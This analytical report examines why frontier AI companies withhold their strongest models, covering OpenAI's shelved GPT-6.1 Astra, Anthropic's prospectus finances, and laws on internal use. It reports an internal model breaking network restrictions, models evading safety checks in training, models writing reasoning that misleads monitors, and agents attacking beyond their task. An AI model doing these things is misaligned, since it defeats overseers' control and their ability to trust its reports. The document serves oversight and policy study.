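OpenAI's mathematics model was still unreleased on 24 November, seven weeks after the company published the manuscripts. OpenAI had already used the model for a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and announced that result in September. By then, on 24 November, the company's staff had therefore had the model for nearly eight weeks at least.

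The gap appears longer when measured by log-perplexity, though the evidence is weaker. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.9 in late 2025, OpenAI's score fell by about 0.08 in the nine months or less before Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol in September. At that pace, a gap of 0.06 would equal up to seven months of progress.

| Evidence | Gap between internal and public models |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About six months |
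| Kokotajlo's guess for a company with AGI | Three to nine months |
| Anthropic's first Mythos-class model, 2026 | Three and a half months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model, by 24 November 2026 | Nearly two months at least, and still growing |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity scores, 2026 | Up to about seven months of progress |

The gap in months between unreleased and public models does not seem to have grown much since GPT-4, but the public now misses more progress with each month of delay. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then fell about as much in the next nine months as it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

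### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, and gave its most specific reason for holding back a model. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

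A model that keeps trying when it is blocked will finish more long tasks, but it is also more dangerous because it is more likely to look for a way around a restriction. If OpenAI trained the model to give up sooner, it would lose some of the improvement that customers were supposed to pay for.

Jain's statement also implies that a model can fail the test for release and still be acceptable inside the company. She said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe everywhere, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar", according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A higher standard for customers makes sense if the danger is misuse, since OpenAI knows its own staff better than it knows the public. It makes less sense if the danger is that the model goes beyond its instructions, because that could also happen when an employee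 uses it.

Whatever its motive, a company with two standards can use some models that its rivals can't buy. In the statements quoted by Beaumont and Israel National News, Jain did not say whether OpenAI's researchers would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI still sold other new models despite the decision. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon. A general policy of withholding new models is therefore unlikely, although the company could still have kept its strongest one back.

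OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through restrictions on its network access, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). It now requires teams to isolate the training environments for such models from the internet. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has also introduced a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and lets staff stop them.

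The pause is stronger evidence of a safety motive than the shelved release, because it slowed OpenAI's own research. It lasted eleven days, more than a fifth of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead on Epoch's index. OpenAI also had its reputation to consider. It was under pressure over its models' behaviour, and it announced the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. But a company concerned only about appearances could have held back the release and kept training.

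### The debate inside the companies

The employees who spoke to Axios in November gave a more general reason for not releasing the newest models: their companies can't establish whether the models are safe. During reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and gets a reward when it passes a test, so it can learn to evade a safety restriction if doing so helps it pass.

Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. Some of the strongest internal models now leave steps out, or write explanations that satisfy a monitor but don't reflect how they reached the answer. If this is happening, a good result on a safety test is weak evidence, because the model may have passed for reasons nobody can see. More testing of the same kind would not solve the problem, so the delay could last much longer than the few months Anthropic needed to prepare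 safeguards for Fable 5.

Some staff think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. One compromise is to sell the models' abilities only through specialised products, which IT之家's *消息称 OpenAI 与 Anthropic 员工警告* compares to how both companies introduced models with strong hacking skills.

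Axios relied on more than two dozen sources, a large number for a report about private discussions, but it did not name them, and alarmed employees have more reason to contact a journalist than others do. The sources' belief that the internal models are far stronger than the public ones is consistent with OpenAI's figures and with the mathematics, although neither can confirm that the gap is so large. unwire.hk points out that the debates do not mean either company has decided to end development or public releases.

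Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Keeping a model internal removes most of the risk of criminal misuse, but it does much less to contain a model that might evade its developer's control, because a model used inside the company can reach private code and the systems that train its successors.

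The employees mainly worry about loss of control, so Anthropic's reply is a good objection to keeping the models for internal use. The objection also applies to Anthropic, whose mathematician was using an unreleased model that month. Anthropic accepts this in the longer version of its reply in IT之家, saying that its responsibility begins with training and covers its own use of its models.

The reply doesn't settle what Anthropic should do instead. Someone who accepts it could agree with Patel that the public should have the models too, so that more people can find their faults, or could conclude that Anthropic should stop building them. The company said only that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", which leaves it free to decide case by case.

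### Whether the companies are protecting a lead

OpenAI gains from using AI in its own research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents could complete 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. By then the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. When OpenAI asked what researchers would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

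These figures measure the value of having good agents, but a lead depends on the added value of having better agents than rivals can use.

AI does not seem to be the main cause of OpenAI's recent progress. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki attributes the steep fall in log-perplexity during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. If he is right, private use of a better model has so far added to OpenAI's lead but has not been its main source.

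Developers usually treat such scores as trade secrets, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He did so to support shared limits on development, which can benefit a company that is already ahead.

Anthropic has not made a comparable disclosure. It may want to hide its position from rivals, but thezvi suggests a legal reason. The company has just sold shares to the public, and American securities law restricts what it can safely announce before 14 December. The legal explanation will be less convincing if Anthropic still says nothing after that date.

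Some employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety. A company keeping its best model for research would be giving up income now for an advantage later, so their complaint suggests overeagerness to sell more than it suggests hoarding. Executives might still hoard if they expected the later advantage to be worth more than the lost income.

Part of the delay may come from the work of finishing a model, rather than from concerns about danger or rivals. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI held back its olympiad model in 2025, OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model was still in development and that public releases needed a high "level of polish". A model that can prove theorems may still be slow, expensive or bad at following ordinary instructions.

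A company may also have a better use for a large model than selling it. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 and never released it. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic instead used it to produce training data for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so most customers would have preferred Sonnet if it was nearly as good. The account is disputed, since Bloomberg had reported that the release was behind schedule.

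OpenAI could do the same with its mathematics model. The public would then never be able to buy that model, but could get much of its ability in a cheaper one.

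## Anthropic's share prospectus and the need for revenue

A developer that keeps its best model for research still has to pay for the computing. The most detailed public figures on that cost come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published it on 26 October 2026 and added newer results on 2 November.

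### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as in the same period of 2025, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
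| July to September | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

The third-quarter loss came largely from $5 billion of computing that Anthropic rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Its net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can swap for shares. These notes become worth more when Anthropic's valuation rises, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though Anthropic has not spent the money.

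Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026) reports that the sale brought in about $91.6 billion before fees, which would raise the total to roughly $223 billion.

The company has promised to spend four times that. Its contracts to buy and lease equipment and services, nearly all for computing, total $895.4 billion. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

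### How much revenue the contracts require

At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year. The contracts require slightly more than that in the first 12 months, then $377.7 billion over the next three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent 47 cents of each dollar of revenue on things other than computing, such as salaries, marketing and fees to the companies that resell Claude. At that rate, 53 cents of each dollar would be left for computing, and Anthropic would need about $220 billion in annual revenue to break even. If other costs fell to a third of revenue, it would need about $175 billion. Revenue would therefore have to roughly triple.

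Investors seem to expect this. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026) reports that the valuation the owners hoped for was based on forecast 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) also concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions a year, and warns that demand for Anthropic's products could be near its peak.

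### How long the money would last

Anthropic has $223 billion, so it doesn't need $220 billion of revenue immediately. The following table gives a rough estimate of how long the company could pay its bills from October 2026 if its revenue stopped growing, fell by half or disappeared. The estimate assumes that other costs stay at their current $21 billion a year and that Anthropic borrows nothing.

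| Yearly revenue | Money lasts, with the share sale | Money would have lasted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| $34 billion | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |
| None | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |

Anthropic could withhold its best model for nearly four years if weaker models kept revenue at its present level, or for about two years if it stopped selling altogether. Both periods are much longer than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed a company with AGI would wait. A six-month delay that reduced revenue by a quarter would cost Anthropic about $8.5 billion, or 4% of its money.

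Lenders would probably react long before the money ran out. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), Anthropic can cover some of its lease payments by giving the chip company Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. Anthropic pays 9% interest if it meets certain revenue conditions and 13% if it doesn't. Missing those conditions would add $1.7 billion a year in interest on the full amount. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount, which would reduce other shareholders' stakes.

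Selling less would not reduce the computing bill much either. In a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic described $518 billion of planned spending, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). One large exception was its contracts with Elon Musk's xAI, most of which the draft allowed Anthropic to cancel at 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since enlarged those deals and now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If the same terms still apply, cancelling could save Anthropic up to $37 billion a year, but it would lose the chips.

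Anthropic's fixed bills give it a strong reason to keep earning, but they also mean it has already promised to pay for the chips it would use for private research.

### What Anthropic earned while it withheld Mythos

Anthropic evidently didn't need to sell its best model to grow quickly. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although it kept Mythos-class models off general sale until 9 June. In the third quarter, with Fable 5 on sale throughout, growth slowed to about 45%.

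But Anthropic did need new models. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This shows how quickly customers move to newer models. It doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months, because many customers would keep using the model they had. For much of the spring, the newest Claude models on sale were weaker than Mythos Preview, so a developer can meet this demand with new models that aren't its best. This supports the claim that competition produces a steady series of weakened models, at least while the developer is ahead.

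The weaker models a developer releases may sell less well once a rival catches up. In the blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' dislike of recent Opus models and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contract and could leave quickly. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

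In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. He was defending his company's safety record, which gave him a reason to stress the sacrifice, but his estimate is plausible because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 during the wait.

### Where the computing goes

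Anthropic uses most of its computing power itself. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%, up from about half.

A shift in spending towards internal research would be one sign that a company was hoarding its models. Anthropic's shift is weak evidence of this, because the cost of training a model counts as research even if Anthropic later sells the model. The share spent on serving customers also fell because serving them became far more profitable. Revenue grew 14-fold, while the cost of serving customers grew only 2.3-fold.

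The split shows how highly Anthropic values research. The company reports that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can meet, so it could have moved chips from research to customers. Each dollar of computing used for customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue on average, although the next customer might have paid less. Anthropic says that it assigns chips where they are most productive. If so, it must have expected research to be worth about as much as the extra sales.

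A chip shortage also reduces the revenue Anthropic loses by withholding its best model. If customers want more than Anthropic can serve, it will sell all the capacity it sets aside for them whichever model it offers, so it loses only the difference between what they would pay for the better model and what they pay for the weaker one.

### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Among the risks to investors, Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that it recently delayed the first stage of training a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's parameters from theft. It also warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less cautious competitors. After releasing a model, the company might discover a dangerous ability and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers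 Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

The last warning gives Anthropic a commercial reason to wait, because finding a fault costs less before customers depend on the model. Fable 5's 18-day suspension in June was a mild example of what can go wrong.

Anthropic does not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the company as willing to admit outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but as expecting the rest of any slowdown to cover the whole industry. He also reads its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. These are his summaries, and he has long argued that AI companies understate the danger.

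If Anthropic believes that it must build AI that builds AI before its rivals do, it has a strong reason to use its best models privately. It also has a strong reason to sell something, because it needs revenue to pay for computing power. In the September draft of its prospectus, it told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Private use and sales conflict only when both would need the same chips or the same model.

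Anthropic also describes the dangers of its plan to use models to help develop new ones. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models write a growing share of its code and do some of its research, "including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore introduce faults into its successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* explains that self-improvement might also produce new models faster than Anthropic can test them. Delaying a release would allow more time for testing, but it would not stop a misaligned model from introducing faults.

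Anthropic reportedly told investors that Amodei's September call to slow AI development, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, does not describe the company's own release timelines, but this wording is unconfirmed. The nearest confirmed statement is in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 5.5, which it released ten days after the essay. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said there that Amodei's call applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, and not to existing models. Anthropic could therefore keep selling new models without contradicting Amodei. The explanation also leaves the company free to decide which of its models belong in the more dangerous category.

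### What shareholders can demand

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary company can delay a product if they think the delay will eventually be profitable. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because they can defend a delay that may never be profitable.

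Outside shareholders also have little power to force a release. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of the board, and the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Public shareholders get one vote per share, but they can't outvote the founders. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) goes further and says they have no voice at all. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

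The same legal freedom would protect a company that withheld its models to get ahead. Directors could tell shareholders that private research would earn more in the long run, and everyone else that the delay was for safety.

Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to reward staff with shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's public duties might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. So far, investors have shown no sign of punishing delay. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose by about 7% that morning. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. A training delay also doesn't reduce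 sales this quarter, unlike withholding a finished model.

### What disclosure rules reveal

A company can be sued for making a false statement in a prospectus, so Anthropic's claim that it delayed training is more credible there than in a blog post. For this reason Tech Trenches, which otherwise scorns Anthropic's warnings, believes the company did postpone something. But outsiders can't check the original date or the reason for the delay.

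The long list of possible dangers is weaker evidence. In Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia University, explains that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for securities fraud if the risk comes true. Anthropic therefore has a reason to list every danger it can think of, even those it considers unlikely.

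Disclosure rules require Anthropic to tell investors more about its finances than about its models. Anthropic left the table of its contracts blank through five confidential amendments and the October filing, then filled it in on 2 November. It also added third-quarter results, which it would have needed if the filing took effect on or after 13 November, because its June accounts would then have been out of date. No similar deadline requires a company to list its unreleased models. American securities law forbids misleading statements but does not generally require a company to reveal every important fact. If Anthropic had a much stronger internal model, it could stay silent about it, but it could not safely tell investors that its public model was the best it had.

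Share ownership also puts pressure on Anthropic to be open. Employees who know about a major unreleased model may have inside information, and the law generally forbids them to trade on it. Anthropic has set about 23 possible dates or events on which existing holders may become free to sell shares. If a secret model were important enough to move the share price, the company might have to announce it before those employees could sell. Because announcing a model is much easier than releasing it, the company would probably publicize withheld models more rather than withhold fewer of them.

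### Safe Superintelligence and the plan to sell nothing

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, set out to avoid these pressures by selling nothing until it had built superintelligence. With no customers, it has no release schedule to meet and no chips tied up in serving them, but it depends entirely on investors' patience.

Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by November 2025. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that month, Sutskever argued that this money went further than it seemed to, because larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers. Anthropic's figures weaken that argument. Even without the computing that served customers, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about twice what Safe Superintelligence had raised in its first year and a half.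 Investors were also willing to fund much more because of Anthropic's sales. Safe Superintelligence might not need as much computing if it found a cheaper route to superintelligence, and Sutskever was betting on new research ideas.

In the same interview, Sutskever expressed doubts about the plan. He said the company might release something earlier because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because there was value in letting the world see and use powerful AI. The first reason is largely financial, since investors will not wait forever, but the second would apply to a company with unlimited money. Sutskever added that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

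### The clause that depended on AGI

Under the original terms of its contracts with Microsoft, OpenAI had an unusual incentive to decide that a model was AGI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology, but those rights did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI could therefore have kept its best model from its largest partner by declaring it AGI.

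The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed to define AGI in financial terms, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. This made it harder for OpenAI to declare early that it had reached AGI. A company that kept its best model entirely to itself would have struggled to show that it could earn that much.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after AGI, but OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026, the companies removed that condition, so the payments continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, however advanced OpenAI's technology becomes.

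OpenAI's welcoming customers to "the AGI era" at Astra's launch in September therefore did not release it from those payments. The revenue share still affects the choice between selling a model and using it privately. If OpenAI owes Microsoft 20% of sales, for example, it keeps 80 cents of each dollar customers pay, but owes nothing on the value of research it does with the model itself. This difference disappears once the payments reach their limit.

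## Laws and agreements on models kept inside companies

A contract that takes a share of sales makes private use of a model slightly more attractive relative to selling it. A law has the same effect if it requires a developer to test a model, report on it or wait before releasing it, but lets the developer use the same model privately without doing any of that.

Suppose a finished model is worth $100 million to its developer if sold and $90 million if kept for research, and complying with a new legal duty costs $20 million.

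| What triggers the duty | Value if sold | Value if kept | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $100 million | $90 million | Sell |
| Release | $80 million | $90 million | Keep |
| Training or internal use | $80 million | $70 million | Sell |

A duty that begins at training doesn't affect whether the developer releases or withholds the model, because it bears the cost either way. A duty that begins at release changes the decision, but only because the two choices were already close. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026, so the cost of writing reports probably wouldn't change its plans, but a compulsory wait of several weeks might.

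### What the laws require

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The federal bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model parameters on request, and would forbid them to deploy a model without complying. But enforcement depends on release, because a model counts as deployed only once it is available "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that a company could break the rules for years by running a powerful model privately, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

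California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model. But the law also requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses the risk of catastrophe from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must review those assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, it sends a confidential summary of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

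The company must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and say whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns and monthly updates on its response.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its provisions on internal use are nearly the same as California's, but Kwon and Casper describe several differences. Developers have only 72 hours to report most critical incidents. They must register with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration every two years. The act has no equivalent of California's whistleblower protection,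 and it covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies can sign a code of practice that sets out how to comply. Whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer depends on interpretations that nobody has yet tested. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". A recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since developers usually connect an internal model to tools and company data before using it, Kwon and Casper think most internal models in serious use would qualify. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific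 research, but they doubt that this covers AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

| Law | What triggers duties on internal models | What the developer must report | To whom | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | Quarterly risk summaries; critical incidents within 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Internal use by a large developer, with a link to New York | Quarterly risk summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
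| EU AI Act and code | Putting a system into service for the company's own use, on one reading | A general risk framework; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |

Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law, SB 315, which Kwon and Casper's comparison does not include. Its effect on withholding will likewise depend on whether any of its duties apply to a model that never leaves the company.

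The two state laws therefore give developers only a small incentive to withhold a model. A developer that keeps its model private avoids the public report and the outside scrutiny that comes with customers, but it still has to assess the model's risks and send the state a summary.

SB 53's definition of a large developer creates a bigger exception. It covers only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold meant to spare small companies. Safe Superintelligence plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence, so it would not have to send California quarterly summaries, however capable its models became.

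### How an internal model can escape notice

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. The first is in their scope, because neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long a company has used a model, how many staff use it, or how much the company relies on the model's work. A developer whose researchers use a new model every day could plausibly call that testing.

The second gap is that an internal model can keep changing after it is assessed. Customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but nobody demands this of an internal model. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on private code and connecting it to new tools. By March the model could be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own definition of a substantial modification. Both state laws let developers write that definition. The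 European code is stricter because it requires a new assessment when capabilities change materially, but the developer still judges what is material.

Quarterly reports can also arrive too late to matter. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely for 42 days before the company announced it. On a 90-day schedule, a regulator might not have received a report on the model's internal risks until after the announcement.

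The third gap is in what regulators know. They can demand detailed evidence only if they know what to ask for and whom to ask. New York's register will list the companies that build frontier models but not the models they are using privately. The quarterly reports are summaries, and neither state has a way to check them against the underlying tests. European regulators get detailed reports on models that a developer places on the market, but for internal models Kwon and Casper expect them to receive mainly a general description of company policy. This expectation is in tension with their reading of the recital, under which many internal models would count as placed on the market and might need a detailed report too.

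In the nuclear and drug industries, by comparison, oversight starts long before the public can buy anything. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, where they have live access to monitoring data. Drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins.

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties should apply when a model does certain things, such as performing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive systems. This targets the right models, but regulators would again depend on the company's description. It would be easier to verify a limit on the total computing a company may use to run a model before it must comply, though that limit could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

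They also list possible penalties, including fines tied to revenue, a ban on releases until the company's internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent their internal models. By the logic of the example above, the first two would work best against companies that earn a lot from customers, and a developer that had already decided to sell nothing would lose little from either. Personal liability would still apply to that developer's executives.

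### What companies could disclose

In April 2025, before California and New York passed their laws, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted or proposed legal texts and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include more than public or commercial release. They addressed their recommendations to the companies, but said they did so because their report was limited in scope, not because they had judged companies the best place to intervene.

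They want developers to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share) before staff start using it. Each company would decide who may use its strongest models and for what, and would set up a board to supervise those decisions and a technical team to enforce them. It would also give selected officials a description of each model before internal use began, and plan with governments for emergencies. All of these steps apply before release, so a company that followed them would not avoid any of them by withholding a model.

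Stix and colleagues suggest that governments offer companies energy supplies and better security in return for transparency about their internal models. This could appeal to a developer that is short of power or worried about spies, but companies can decline. The deal would also give governments a reason to help the leading companies move faster.

Charnock and colleagues concentrate on what a company should report once it is using a model internally. They ask about the model's abilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for it. They accept that some answers are costly to give, so they name four that should come first:

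- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it would respond to them
- broadly, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards apply to the internal models
- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

Regular answers to the second question would let people outside the companies directly measure the gap between internal and public models, which they cannot do now. Charnock and colleagues think Anthropic's and OpenAI's own safety policies may already require much of this information.

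They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to a new model's system card. A company publishes a system card when it announces or releases a model, so the card would leave out work by models that the company never announces or releases.

The main objection to disclosure is that it can speed up rivals, who may copy a company that moves its computing power to internal research. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose that companies publish only broad summaries and give the sensitive figures to regulators, or to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements.

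This answer works better for computing figures than for abilities, because a rival doesn't need exact numbers to react to news that a competitor's private model is far better than anything on sale. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, such news is dangerous mainly when it shows that the race is close. A regulator that receives reports privately can track the gap without provoking rivals, as long as nothing leaks. But confidential reports can spread, since California may pass them to its legislature, the governor and the federal government.

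Disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for their own faults, because they would have to report what they found. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews would reduce this problem.

Nobody can rely on the reports unless someone checks them, and outside evaluators have begun to do so. For an assessment METR published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. Earlier that year, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

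### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants to make this kind of access permanent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that he argued this because AI had begun to help build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in the Hugging Face incident. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

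His first step is for each leading developer to give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished models. They could therefore see models the company had no plans to sell, and the company could not avoid their scrutiny by withholding a model.

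Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too. These are public promises, and each company can still influence what its evaluators may publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Nathan Calvin's guess that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains measurements the company has not released. Calvin had no inside information, but his guess illustrates how an evaluator could know the size of the gap between a company's internal and public models while the public does not.

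In Amodei's second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would do much more to change the race, but it is harder to arrange. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, so an agreement among the leading developers to hold back could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. He insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports export restrictions on chips and stronger protection against distillation.

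In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed principles for AI legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily to follow them. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state laws. That position would protect the duties on internal use in California and New York, which are stricter than any provision regulators could enforce against an unreleased model under the 2025 federal bill.

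### A common limit on training

OpenAI's proposal would stop developers from building some models. Jakub Pachocki, who published the company's log-perplexity scores in November, wants developers to agree on a score that none of them will pass until they reach a safety milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is developing a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He thinks the need is urgent because AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

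A limit of this kind applies to training, so a company could not avoid it by keeping the model private. The limit would also make hoarding less worthwhile. Suppose a leader reaches the limit six months before its rival and can go no further. The rival catches up on this measure six months later, so the leader has a strong reason to earn what it can from its model before then.

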